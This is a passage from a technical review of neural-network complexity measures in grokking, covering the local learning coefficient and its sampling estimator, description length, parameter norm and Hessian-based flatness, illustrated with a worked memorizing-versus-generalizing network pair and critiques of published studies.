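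Lau and colleagues give the example in response to Skalse, who had argued that explaining neural networks' preference for simple functions by a preference for low λ is tautological. They agree that λ measures complexity for a particular model, not the complexity of the task. They suspect that neural networks differ from their example, because a network's parameters act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they leave the question to future work.

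### Why λ log n overstates the cost of memorizing

At n = 1,000, λ log n is 3,454 nats for the memorizing network and 262 for the generalizing one. These values exceed the curvature terms of the Laplace approximation at α = 1, only slightly for the generalizing network but by more than a factor of two for the memorizing one.

| Training examples | λ log n, memorizing (nats) | Curvature term, memorizing (nats) | λ log n, generalizing (nats) | Curvature term, generalizing (nats) |
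|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 1,568 | 262 | 213 |
| 10,000 | 46,052 | 15,677 | 350 | 300 |

In the Laplace approximation with α = 1, a well-determined direction of curvature h contributes about ½ log(n·h), which is ½ log n + ½ log h. The asymptotic formula includes the first part in λ log n and leaves the second in the bounded remainder. This works for the generalizing network because its curvatures stay at about 1 and 1/4 as the number of examples n grows, so the remainder stays at about −50 nats.

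For the memorizing network, each curvature is 22/n, so each stored example adds about 1.6 nats regardless of the dataset's size, and the actual curvature term grows in proportion to n. The ½ log h parts total −1,908 nats at n = 1,000 and keep falling as n grows. Because λ is n/2, λ log n grows as n log n, faster than the actual curvature term.

The formula does not allow for this because it keeps the solution fixed while the data accumulate. Suppose the memorizing network keeps its list of 1,000 examples while new ones arrive from all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each stored input then makes up about one millionth of the data, and n·h is large only when n is well above 48,000. By then the network has stored only a small fraction of the examples, and each of the others adds half a nat to the misfit. The memorizing network therefore does not fit the data where the asymptotic formula applies,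 and the comparison at equal loss is no longer relevant. A solution that stores a fixed list of tasks suits the theory better, since new sequences from the same tasks do not lengthen the list.

The error doesn't change the ranking of the pair, but it overstates the gap between them. At n = 1,000, the complexity gap is 3,191 nats with λ log n and 1,355 with the curvature terms. A switch condition based on λ log n would therefore require more than twice the loss advantage to favour the memorizing network.

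### Estimating λ by sampling

For most trained networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises under random changes to the parameters. Suppose the changes follow a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(θ)), where the inverse temperature β makes the posterior broader if it is below 1. Since the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss has a density proportional to

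ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε).

The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ. This gives exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, a value for which Watanabe had shown that the average loss reproduces the leading terms of the free energy. At n = 1,000, nβ is about 145. To keep the samples near θ*, they multiply the distribution by exp(−γ‖θ − θ*‖²/2), where a larger γ holds the samples closer. The estimate is

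λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*).

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

(η/2)·[−nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ* − θ)] + noise of variance η,

with the gradient computed on a small batch of examples. A step costs about as much as a training step, which makes the method feasible for large networks.

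The user must choose the step size η, the number of steps, γ, nβ and the batch size. Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important. If it is too small, the sampler does not reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the sampler diverge. If γ is too large, it outweighs the loss. They suggest values of γ between 1 and 10 for difficult cases. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point.

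The main check on accuracy uses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity, because Aoyagi derived their exact learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated 545 random networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They ran 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps on each and used only the last tenth. The estimates followed the known values closely across the whole range, including at minima that training had found. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the global minima, which may differ from the value at the minimum sampled. Lau and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each size class, using advice they had developed mainly on deep linear networks.

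For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, no exact value exists, so Lau and colleagues compared only relative values under the same sampler settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. They conjecture, but have not proved, that replacing the ball around θ* with the γ term leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions.

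### How the estimate depends on the sampler

If the loss were exactly quadratic around θ*, the estimate would be

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβ·h_i / (nβ·h_i + γ).

This is half of MacKay's count, with nβ in place of n and γ in place of the prior precision α. Like that count, it reflects the rank of the Hessian when γ is small and the trace, a measure of flatness, when γ is large. For the worked pair at r = 1 with nβ = 145, the formula gives:

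| γ | Estimate, memorizing (exact λ = 500) | Estimate, generalizing (exact λ = 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 485 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 381 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 121 | 30.1 |
| 100 | 15 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

An actual sampler would return different values at the small γ values, because its steps would leave the quadratic region. At γ = 1, a parameter with no effect on the loss has a standard deviation of 1. Together, a neuron's 20 input weights and bias then shift its weighted sum by about 4.6, far more than the 1 needed to switch it on or off. Silent neurons would also start to fire. To stay local, the sampler needs a γ of around 1,000 or more, and an accurate estimate then requires nβ far above 145.

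Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect in a real network in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They estimated λ repeatedly for the same trained model, changing only γ and the sampler's step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with γ. They concluded that theoretical and estimated values are difficult to compare exactly, and that two estimates can be compared only if they use the same settings. In their main experiments they fixed nβ at 30 and γ at 5 and interpreted the results only up to an unknown scale.

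When the settings are fixed, estimates can be compared to judge whether the coefficient rises or falls between checkpoints of one run, or which of several similar models has the higher one. Fixed settings do not preserve the ratios between coefficients. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the quadratic formula gives 58 and 23 for the worked pair, a ratio of 2.5, whereas the exact coefficients differ by a factor of 13. An estimate in nats, such as λ̂ log n, is even less reliable, because the switch condition compares it with a loss gap of definite size, while the size of λ̂ depends on the settings.

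Even the ranking can be wrong. The γ term penalizes distance in the raw parameters, so the estimate, unlike λ, is not invariant to reparameterization. At γ = 100 and nβ = 145, the quadratic formula gives 6.5 for a memorizing network with r = 2.14 and 10.7 for a generalizing one with r = 1, the reverse of the true order. Parameters often shrink during grokking, so a change in the estimate could be partly due to that shrinkage. Repeating the measurement over a range of γ would help to detect this.

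*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) similarly advises researchers to state the localization radius and check whether the trend over training persists across a useful range of scales. It treats the radius as the spatial scale of the measurement rather than a numerical detail. When the radius is very small, the pull towards θ* and the local slope dominate the estimate.

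A better sampler can reduce the dependence on step size. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients. Versions of SGLD that adapt the step for each parameter, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Researchers still have to use judgement to choose nβ and γ. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampling, swept over step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints and chose values mainly by looking at plots of the loss to see whether the sampler had settled.

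### Closed forms for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in a network small enough to analyse, so λ can be calculated there without the sampler. The network learns addition modulo a prime p. Its input is a vector of length 2p, with a 1 in each half to mark one of the two numbers, and it has one output for each of the p possible answers. It has K hidden neurons without biases, each of which squares its weighted input instead of applying a ReLU. The loss is squared error.

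For the memorizing stage, they assume that the first layer stays at its random initial values while the output weights fit the training data. The model is then a linear regression on K features for each of the p outputs. The coefficient λ is half the number of output weights that the data determine, so it is at most pK/2.

For the generalizing stage, both layers can vary. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying its input weights by c and dividing its output weights by c² leaves its output unchanged, so one of the 3p directions has no effect. If the neurons are otherwise in general position, with no special relations among them, the total is

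λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as K is not too large. Cullen and colleagues call this a generic reference value.

Their main training experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. With these numbers, the formulas give at most 53 × 1,024/2 = 27,136 for the memorizing stage and 1,024 × 158/2 = 80,896 for the generalizing stage. The paper proposes the opposite ranking, in which grokking leads from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. Cullen and colleagues do not compare the two values at these sizes. The ratio of the two formulas is 3 − 1/p for every width, so the generic generalizing value is almost three times the upper limit for memorizing whenever the widths are equal.

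The ranking may not be reversed if the trained network effectively uses only K_eff distinct neurons, because, as they remark, K_eff then replaces K in the generalizing formula. The coefficient falls below 27,136 only if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the width. Their experiments don't settle whether this happens. The final estimate of λ rose in proportion to K, which they took as a sign that wider networks are not a small solution plus redundant neurons. That reading supports the generic case, in which the ranking is reversed. However, the memorizing formula is also proportional to K, and so is the generalizing formula if K_eff is a fixed fraction of the width, so the trend cannot distinguish these possibilities.

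The two values also come from different models, since only one includes first-layer weights. This choice causes part of the reversal. Letting the memorizing solution's first layer vary can only add directions that affect the loss, so its λ would stay the same or rise.

The value of 80,896 also exceeds the theoretical limit for a perfect fit. With squared error and a perfect fit, λ cannot exceed half the number of outputs the network has to match. The complete table has 53² = 2,809 pairs with 53 outputs each, which limits λ to about 74,400. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs and estimated λ from the training data, which lowers the limit to just under 30,000.

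The formula exceeds these limits because it counts directions that don't affect the loss on this task. Each output is a quadratic function of the input, and for p = 53 such a function has 5,671 independent coefficients. But there are only 2,809 inputs with a single 1 in each half, so many changes to the coefficients leave the loss the same. The theorem behind the formula requires the loss to depend on every direction counted, which isn't true here.

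On the training loss with both layers free to vary, the memorizing solution's λ should therefore lie between 27,136 and just under 30,000. The lower figure applies because 1,024 random squared features are almost surely independent on the 1,123 training pairs. A generic generalizing solution has the same upper limit, so the two could be nearly equal. To be clearly simpler, the generalizing solution must have a special structure, with far fewer distinct neurons or with relations among them that remove directions. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may violate the assumption of general position and have a lower λ than predicted. Their estimates fall as the network generalizes, which the closed forms do not predict.

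## Description length

The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to write it down. This number depends on the code, which is the rule for turning strings of bits back into solutions. We can describe a network's parameters or only the function they compute. If we describe only the function, rescaling the parameters in a way that preserves it doesn't change the description length.

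### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general definition uses computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer print x. A short program can print a million ones, but a million random coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of these strings has a program that saves more than ten bits.

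K also depends on the choice of computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one computer simulate the other. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it could easily decide a comparison between 12 bits and 1,000. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that there are training objectives for transformers whose minimizer compresses any dataset optimally, again up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's resources grow.

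No algorithm can compute K. If one existed, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the K of the string it prints could not exceed a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression gives an upper bound on K, because a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original. But no general method can rule out a shorter program.

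### Two-part codes

The minimum description length principle avoids this problem by fixing a code in advance. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode the data. Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that, for any probability distribution over a countable set of models, there is a code that spends −log₂ π bits on a model of probability π, ignoring rounding. A model with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. Choosing a code for the models is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior. The encoded data has length n times the average loss (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the total has the same form as the score that trades misfit against complexity.

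The sender has to round continuous parameters. For example, 10,000 tosses of a coin determine its probability of heads to within about 0.01, and stating a probability that precisely takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Extra digits would lengthen the first part and barely shorten the second. The useful precision grows as √n, so each parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits, and k parameters take (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. Grünwald and Roos state this result for sufficiently regular models, which exclude neural networks.

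Some codes avoid rounding the parameters by encoding the data in one part. One such code averages the probability of the data over the prior. Its length is minus the log evidence, so the free energy is a description length.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found experimentally that deep networks can compress their training data, even when the bits needed to encode their many parameters are counted.

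### The worked pair under three codes

We can describe the functions of the two networks in at least three ways. A full list gives every input on which the output is nonzero, with its label. Each entry takes 20 + 1 = 21 bits, so the memorizing network takes 21,000 bits. If the receiver already has the 1,000 training inputs in order, a label list needs only one bit per label, or 1,000 bits. A coordinate code names the coordinates that matter and gives the output for each of their sign patterns. Naming one of the 190 possible pairs of coordinates takes 8 bits, and giving the outputs for the four sign patterns takes 4 more, so the generalizing network takes 12 bits.

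| Code | Memorizing network (bits) | Generalizing network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of inputs and labels | 21,000 | 22,020,096 |
| Label list, inputs already known | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Relevant coordinates and output table | about 1,660,000 | 12 |

Each code ranks the networks differently. The generalizing network has a nonzero output on all 1,048,576 inputs, so its full list is very long. The label list, which specifies outputs only on the training inputs, gives a tie. In the coordinate code, the memorizing network needs a table over all 20 coordinates with three possible outputs.

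A more useful code would allow any of these formats and use two bits to identify which one follows. Ignoring those two bits, the gap is 20,988 bits (about 14,500 nats) if the receiver lacks the inputs and 988 bits (about 685 nats) if the receiver has them. The critical dataset size also depends on whether the receiver has the inputs. With the full list, memorizing even one example takes more bits than the rule, while with the label list, memorizing the dataset takes fewer bits until there are 12 examples.

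Neither list is the shortest possible description. The order of the entries in the full list doesn't matter, so omitting it saves log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. The labels also follow the rule, so the sender can replace all 1,000 of them with the 12-bit rule and an instruction to output 0 on any other input. This leaves about 11,480 bits, nearly all of which identify the stored inputs.

If the receiver already has the inputs, the sender needs to send only the rule and the instruction. The memorizing network then takes hardly more bits to describe than the generalizing one, so the 988-bit gap came from ignoring the pattern in the labels. Random labels would have no such pattern. If ten of the 1,000 labels were flipped, identifying them would add 78 bits, plus a few bits for the number of exceptions.

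Whether to treat the inputs as known depends on the purpose. Miller and colleagues use a definition in which the sender and receiver agree beforehand on the software, the training algorithm and the training inputs. They require the shared information to be small or common to all the models compared. This definition suits sending labels, but it can mislead when we use description length to predict generalization.

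A bound quoted by DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, shows why. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error is at most

training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the generalizing network's 12 bits give a bound of about 0.1. The memorizing network's 21,000 bits give 3.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Its 1,000-bit label list would give 0.71, yet the network is wrong on 99.9% of inputs. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires a code chosen before seeing the data, because the label list depends on the training inputs.

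### Compressing networks during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues measured description length in networks that grok. They trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the pairs. When they compressed the raw parameters with bzip2, a standard file compressor, the compressed size stayed almost the same throughout training. They attribute this to random information left over from initialization and training, which a lossless compressor has to preserve.

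To remove this information, they coarse-grained each network, replacing its parameters with simpler ones that changed the training loss by less than a tolerance ε. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Approximate each weight matrix by one of lower rank, where this saves parameters.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the loss has changed by less than ε, and if so compress the result with bzip2.
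4. Search over the rank threshold and the grid spacing for the smallest file.

The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than files compressed with bzip2 alone. In the networks that grokked, complexity peaked during memorization and fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their complexity usually stayed high.

The file size is an upper bound that depends on the compressor and on ε. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the bounds were about twice as large, and the rise and fall was no longer visible for addition and subtraction in the networks trained with weight decay. If complexity appears not to fall, the compressor may be too weak. A larger ε also gives a smaller file, because it allows a network that fits less well. One of their comparisons uses ε = 1, while guessing uniformly among the 113 answers gives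 a loss of about 4.7 nats.

They also designed a regularizer to make networks more compressible. It adds noise to the weights during training, so that the network can't rely on their finer digits, and combines this with weight decay and a penalty on spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. For singular values σ_i scaled to sum to one, spectral entropy is −Σσ_i log σ_i. Its exponential acts as an effective rank, which is 4 for four equal singular values and close to 1 when a single one dominates. This regularizer produced the most compressible networks.

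This result is partly built in, because the noise makes coarse rounding possible and the entropy penalty makes the low-rank step effective. So the runs with weight decay alone are better evidence that generalization itself makes a network more compressible. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that a transition in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the network first learned the rule for another reason and then lost the memorized information. Even their best networks were too complex for the generalization bound to be informative, which they consider unsurprising for such large networks trained on so little data.

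### When the norm is a description length

DeMoss and colleagues argue that the parameter norm is an inadequate proxy for complexity. A positive parameter with range R and precision t can hold log₂(R/t) bits, so halving R removes one bit, but halving t restores it. Weight decay limits R but not t, so a network with small weights can still store information in their finer digits. Information can also lie in relations between parameters, such as the rank of a weight matrix.

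This is a convincing argument about what the norm can miss, but the experiments don't test it directly because DeMoss and colleagues did not plot the norm alongside compressed size. The two might have fallen together in their runs.

Miller and colleagues, by contrast, derive the squared norm from a description length. They treat the parameters as independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and round them to a fixed grid. With standard deviation s and grid spacing t, the code length in nats is

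‖θ‖²/(2s²) + k·log(s√(2π)/t),

where k is the number of parameters. The first term is the familiar penalty from a Gaussian prior, and the second cancels between networks of equal size if s and t are fixed.

The worked pair shows how inefficient this code can be. With s = 1 and t = 0.01, the second term is about 121,500 nats for each network. The generalizing network takes about 175,000 bits in total, compared with 12 in the coordinate code, and the memorizing network takes about 451,000. The difference of roughly 275,500 bits is 13 times the length of the memorizing network's full list. A bias of −19 takes 260 bits more than a bias of zero under this Gaussian, and the code adds these 260 bits 1,000 times even though all the biases are equal.

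If the sender chooses the best s for each network, the first term becomes a constant, k/2, and the second contains k·log‖θ‖. The code still ranks networks of equal size by norm, but the difference between their code lengths now depends on the logarithm of the norm instead of its square, which changes the trade-off with misfit. Other priors lead to other norms. For example, if the prior density falls exponentially with a parameter's absolute value, the code length depends on the ℓ1 norm.

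Precision matters as well. In Miller and colleagues' more general definition, the sender draws the parameters from a distribution around the solution, and its description length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between this distribution and the prior. For one parameter with mean μ and standard deviation σ, under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s, this is

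μ²/(2s²) + σ²/(2s²) − ½ + log(s/σ).

If μ = 0 and s = 1, a parameter that must be accurate to σ = 0.1 takes 1.8 nats to describe, and one that must be accurate to σ = 0.01 takes 4.1. Both have the same mean, so a norm penalty is the same for both. Norm and description length are therefore equivalent only if the code is Gaussian and both s and the precision are fixed in advance.

### The LLC as a code length

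In 2025, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, showed that the local learning coefficient also corresponds to a code. Their theorem concerns redundancy, the number of extra nats a code uses compared with one based on the true distribution. If some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution, there is a two-part code whose redundancy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

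where λ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution and m its multiplicity. These are also the leading complexity terms of the free energy.

The sender and receiver first agree on a finite set of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can represent is within a tolerance ε of at least one member. They give each member a code of length log(total parameter volume / volume of settings within ε of it), so distributions that more parameter settings can represent get shorter codes. The sender finds the best-fitting distribution, sends the code for the nearest member of the set, and uses that member to encode the data.

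The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, because rounding then adds only a bounded number of nats to the data part. A coarser tolerance would lengthen the data part by more than it shortens the model part, and a finer one would lengthen the model part without shortening the total message. At the best tolerance, the model part has length λ log n plus smaller terms, by the same volume scaling as in the free energy. For a regular model with k parameters, λ log n is the usual (k/2) log n.

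Urdshals and colleagues also apply the leading term to separate minima of the loss. For the worked pair at n = 1,000, λ log n is 379 bits for the generalizing network and 4,983 bits for the memorizing one, which is still an overestimate. The generalizing network takes far more than 12 bits because this code must also specify the weights on irrelevant inputs. The memorizing network takes fewer bits than in a full list because the data determine only one direction per example.

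The theorem thus connects the LLC to one particular code, in which the network's architecture determines what is short. A network with a short code can be far from simple in the ordinary sense. In Lau and colleagues' one-parameter model, for example, the random lookup table has the lower λ, so for large n it also has the shorter code. A discussion of the LessWrong post *Simple versus Short* gives a more realistic reason for such differences. An error-correcting layer can make the loss less sensitive to other parameters, which enlarges the volume of good settings without reducing the number of parameters the network uses.

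The proof assumes independent examples, a bounded parameter space and a finite set of outcomes whose probabilities stay above some positive minimum. Urdshals and colleagues consider the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each full context window as one example, which makes the assumption more reasonable for pretraining but doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

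### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether a lower LLC goes with greater compressibility. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose training checkpoints are published. They compressed the models mainly by quantization, which rounds every parameter to one of a limited number of values. They measured compressibility by the critical number of intervals n_q, the smallest number at which the loss rose by at most 0.5. A larger n_q means a less compressible model. They compared n_q with LLC estimates for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

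| Compression or perturbation | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range of values chosen to minimize loss | Critical n_q rises linearly over selected checkpoints, with R² of about 0.98 or higher |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest parameter | Critical n_q still rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Low-rank factorization of some weight matrices | Models mostly become less compressible as the estimate rises, but the largest levels off late in training |
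| Noise proportional to each parameter | Models mostly tolerate less noise as the estimate rises |
| Noise of the same size on every parameter | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

The linear relation between the LLC and the critical n_q for quantization is strong, but the fits exclude some checkpoints, and both quantities rise with training time in most models. Plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives similar curves, so any other quantity that grew steadily within a single run could show a similar correlation. Comparing models with different LLCs at the same training step would be a better test.

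The theory also predicts a different relation from the one they found. Urdshals and colleagues argue that the volume of a grid cell should not exceed the volume of good parameter settings. For a model with d parameters, this gives

log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. The number of bits, log₂ n_q, should therefore be linear in λ, whereas the reported fits are linear in n_q itself. The two can look alike over a narrow range, but the good fit doesn't confirm the formula. The predicted size is also far too small. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, a range that Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. For the largest model at ε = 0.5, they would imply less than a millionth of a bit per parameter.

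Even with an exact λ, comparing volumes would not guarantee that a grid cell fits inside the region of good settings. For example, if only one of a model's 100 parameters affects the loss, through the term w², then λ is 1/2. Keeping the excess loss below 0.0001 requires that parameter to be accurate to within 0.01, so a grid that treats every parameter the same needs a spacing of about 0.02, whereas the volume condition would allow a spacing of 0.955. Ordinary quantization uses the same grid for all parameters, so it can't take full advantage of the 99 that don't affect the loss.

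Flatness might explain part of the correlation. Rounding to a grid of spacing Δ acts roughly like random noise of variance Δ²/12, so in a quadratic approximation it raises the loss by Δ²·Tr H/24. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC with nβ = 30 and a localization strength of γ = 300. With γ this large, the estimate also behaves largely like the trace, as long as most curvatures are well below 10. Models with a larger trace would be harder to quantize and have higher LLC estimates, whatever their true λ.

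But this can't be the whole explanation. At a fixed range of values, it predicts that the critical n_q grows as the square root of the LLC estimate, not linearly. It also predicts that tolerance for equal-sized noise falls steadily as the estimate rises, but Urdshals and colleagues found no simple relation. They attribute this to changes in the size of the parameters during training.

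## Studies that track several measures through the same training run

In the base case, with 1,000 training examples and r = 1, the worked pair has these values under the five measures:

| Measure | Memorizing network | Generalizing network | Simpler or flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm ‖θ‖ | 618 | 4 | Generalizing |
| Flatness, trace of the Hessian | 22 | 22 | Tie |
| Flatness, largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1 | Memorizing |
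| Effective parameter count (MacKay's, α = 1) | 957 | 76 | Generalizing |
| Local learning coefficient λ | 500 | 38 | Generalizing |
| Description length, if the receiver lacks the training inputs | 21,000 bits | 12 bits | Generalizing |

Four of the five measures are lower for the generalizing network, by a factor of about 13 for the effective parameter count and the LLC, 155 for the norm and 1,750 for the description length.

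The two networks have the same trace only at equal r. At the scales that weight decay selects, the generalizing network has the lower trace but still the higher largest eigenvalue. If trained networks resemble this pair, a run with weight decay that moves from memorizing to generalizing should lower every measure in the table except the largest eigenvalue. Several studies tested parts of this pattern by following two or more measures through training, although for curvature they mostly report the trace. Disagreements between their measures can change which solution an accuracy-complexity explanation favors only if they concern the ranking of the memorizing and generalizing solutions, not of two versions of the generalizing solution.

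### Norm and local learning coefficient

The LLC and the parameter norm agreed in an informal experiment on modular addition, which used the same sampling software as Cullen and colleagues. As a small network grokked, the LLC estimate followed the test loss closely, even though it was computed from the training data alone. In a few further runs with nearly the same settings, the parameter norm followed much the same curve, so both measures fell as the network generalized.

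We would expect this from the worked pair, but the result doesn't distinguish the norm from the local learning coefficient (LLC). A training run on such a small task has one large event, and many quantities that respond to it will look alike. No general theorem relates the norm to the LLC, and the two enter the free energy as separate terms.

The two can move in opposite directions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout training for two kinds of transformer. One was a two-layer language model without the usual feed-forward layers, trained once. The other learns to do linear regression from examples in its input, and was trained with five random seeds. According to the LessWrong post *stagewise development in neural networks*, the models had about 3 million and 50,000 parameters respectively.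 Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide each run into stages, and most of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's structure and behaviour.

In one stage of the language model's training and two stages of the regression transformers' training, the LLC fell while the loss stayed roughly constant. In the regression transformers, the norm rose at the same time. Because these stages come late and barely change the loss, the network seems to have kept the same way of doing in-context regression while the two measures moved in opposite directions. Nothing suggests that it was replacing a memorized list with a rule.

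The estimator can cause part of the disagreement when the norm rises and the LLC estimate falls. Suppose the scale r of the memorizing network in the worked pair rises from 0.23 to 1. Its function and its exact λ of 500 stay the same, but its norm grows from about 198 to 618. With the sampler settings of Cullen and colleagues (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), the LLC estimate given by the quadratic formula drops from about 355 to 58. The norm can therefore rise and the estimate fall when only the network's scale changes. Hoogland and colleagues found structural changes, so scale alone is unlikely to fully explain their curves.

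### Local learning coefficient and trace

The most thorough comparison of the LLC with flatness is in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their main experiment on modular addition, Cullen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, and averaged the curves over 100 random seeds. They estimated the trace of the Hessian H with Hutchinson's method, which avoids computing the whole matrix. For each estimate, they averaged vᵀHv over 100 random vectors v whose entries have mean zero and variance one. The expected value of vᵀHv is the trace.

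The LLC estimate and the trace stayed close together until the end of grokking. Both peaked before validation accuracy jumped, and both then fell. Once training and validation accuracy had levelled off, the LLC estimate continued down to a plateau while the trace began to rise, so the two diverged only within the generalizing solution. By both measures, that solution is simpler than the memorizing one.

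The close agreement during grokking may be partly due to the sampler. When all curvatures are well below 0.17, the quadratic formula for the estimate reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the trace, which is three times the trace at these settings. The estimate and the trace then have to move together, whatever happens to the true λ.

Cullen and colleagues attribute the later split to continued weight decay, which simplifies the representation while sharpening the remaining directions. A small example shows that this would produce the pattern they found. With 100 directions of curvature 0.01, the trace is 1 and the formula gives an estimate of 2.8. If training leaves only four directions, each with curvature 0.5, the trace doubles to 2 and the estimate falls to 1.5. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so it has no upper limit, while each direction can add at most ½ to the estimate.

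Cullen and colleagues conclude that curvature alone is an incomplete measure of complexity. Their curves support this for the Hessian trace, but the loss in their example is only quadratic. MacKay's count, computed with the same constants, is exactly twice the LLC estimate here and would fall by the same proportion. Showing that the LLC captures something the Hessian misses would require comparing it with a count over all the Hessian's eigenvalues.

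The regression transformers of Hoogland and colleagues may be a similar case. The LLC fell during two stages of training, and the trace of the Hessian apparently did not reflect the second fall. Again, the two measures disagree late in training, and the disagreement does not appear to separate a memorizing solution from a generalizing one.

### Norm and the number of linear maps

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, compared the norm with a measure outside the five, the linear mapping number. It generalizes a simple count for ReLU networks, which divide their input space into regions and apply one linear map in each. In the worked pair, the training inputs use 1,000 such maps in the memorizing network and four in the generalizing one. The linear mapping number extends the idea to smooth activation functions in three steps:

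1. For each pair of inputs, move from one to the other in a straight line, recording the output at 21 evenly spaced points.
2. Measure how well a straight line fits each output coordinate along the way, using the squared correlation, and average over the coordinates. The result is 1 if the network acts as a single linear map between the two inputs.
3. Put these values in a matrix, scale the absolute values of its eigenvalues to sum to one, and raise 2 to the power of their entropy in bits.

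If the inputs form c equal groups, with perfectly linear connections inside each group and none between groups, the procedure gives exactly c. A deep network without nonlinearities always scores 1, whatever its norm, which is the best argument Liu and colleagues give for preferring their measure.

The experiments used three-layer networks trained for 20,000 steps with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.2. The tasks were addition modulo 31, composing permutations of four objects, and XOR on five-bit strings (comparing two strings bit by bit and marking where they differ). In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when the network reached perfect training accuracy until it reached perfect test accuracy. Over this period, test loss had a nearly linear relation to the linear mapping number but a curved relation to the norm.

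The straighter relation is a weak reason for choosing a complexity measure, though Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage. To tell which of two solutions is simpler, we need only the order of their values, and a curved relation preserves that order as long as it never reverses. The result also depends on the layer. Liu and colleagues measured the map from the first hidden layer to the output, since the curves for the embedding layer and the second hidden layer flattened soon after memorization.

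The two measures disagreed more clearly on XOR. After the network had generalized, its linear mapping number rose from about 15 to about 20 and then fell again, while the norm showed no corresponding change. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two correct methods. Each pair of bits can take four values, but a network that treats (0,1) and (1,0) alike needs only three cases. Across five positions, this symmetric method needs 15 cases and the other needs 20. These counts fit the measured values well, but Liu and colleagues did not examine the network's internal computation to confirm the explanation. If they are right, both methods generalize, and the norm did not reflect a change that does not involve memorization.

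Notsawo and colleagues cite experiments with deeper networks on MNIST in which the norm also predicted generalization poorly, while changes in the rank of internal features predicted it better.

### Algorithmic complexity of the weights

*Grokking as Compression* measures the function between inputs. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead applied a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity to the weights. They trained a 48-layer transformer on the four arithmetic operations modulo 97 and analysed it at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

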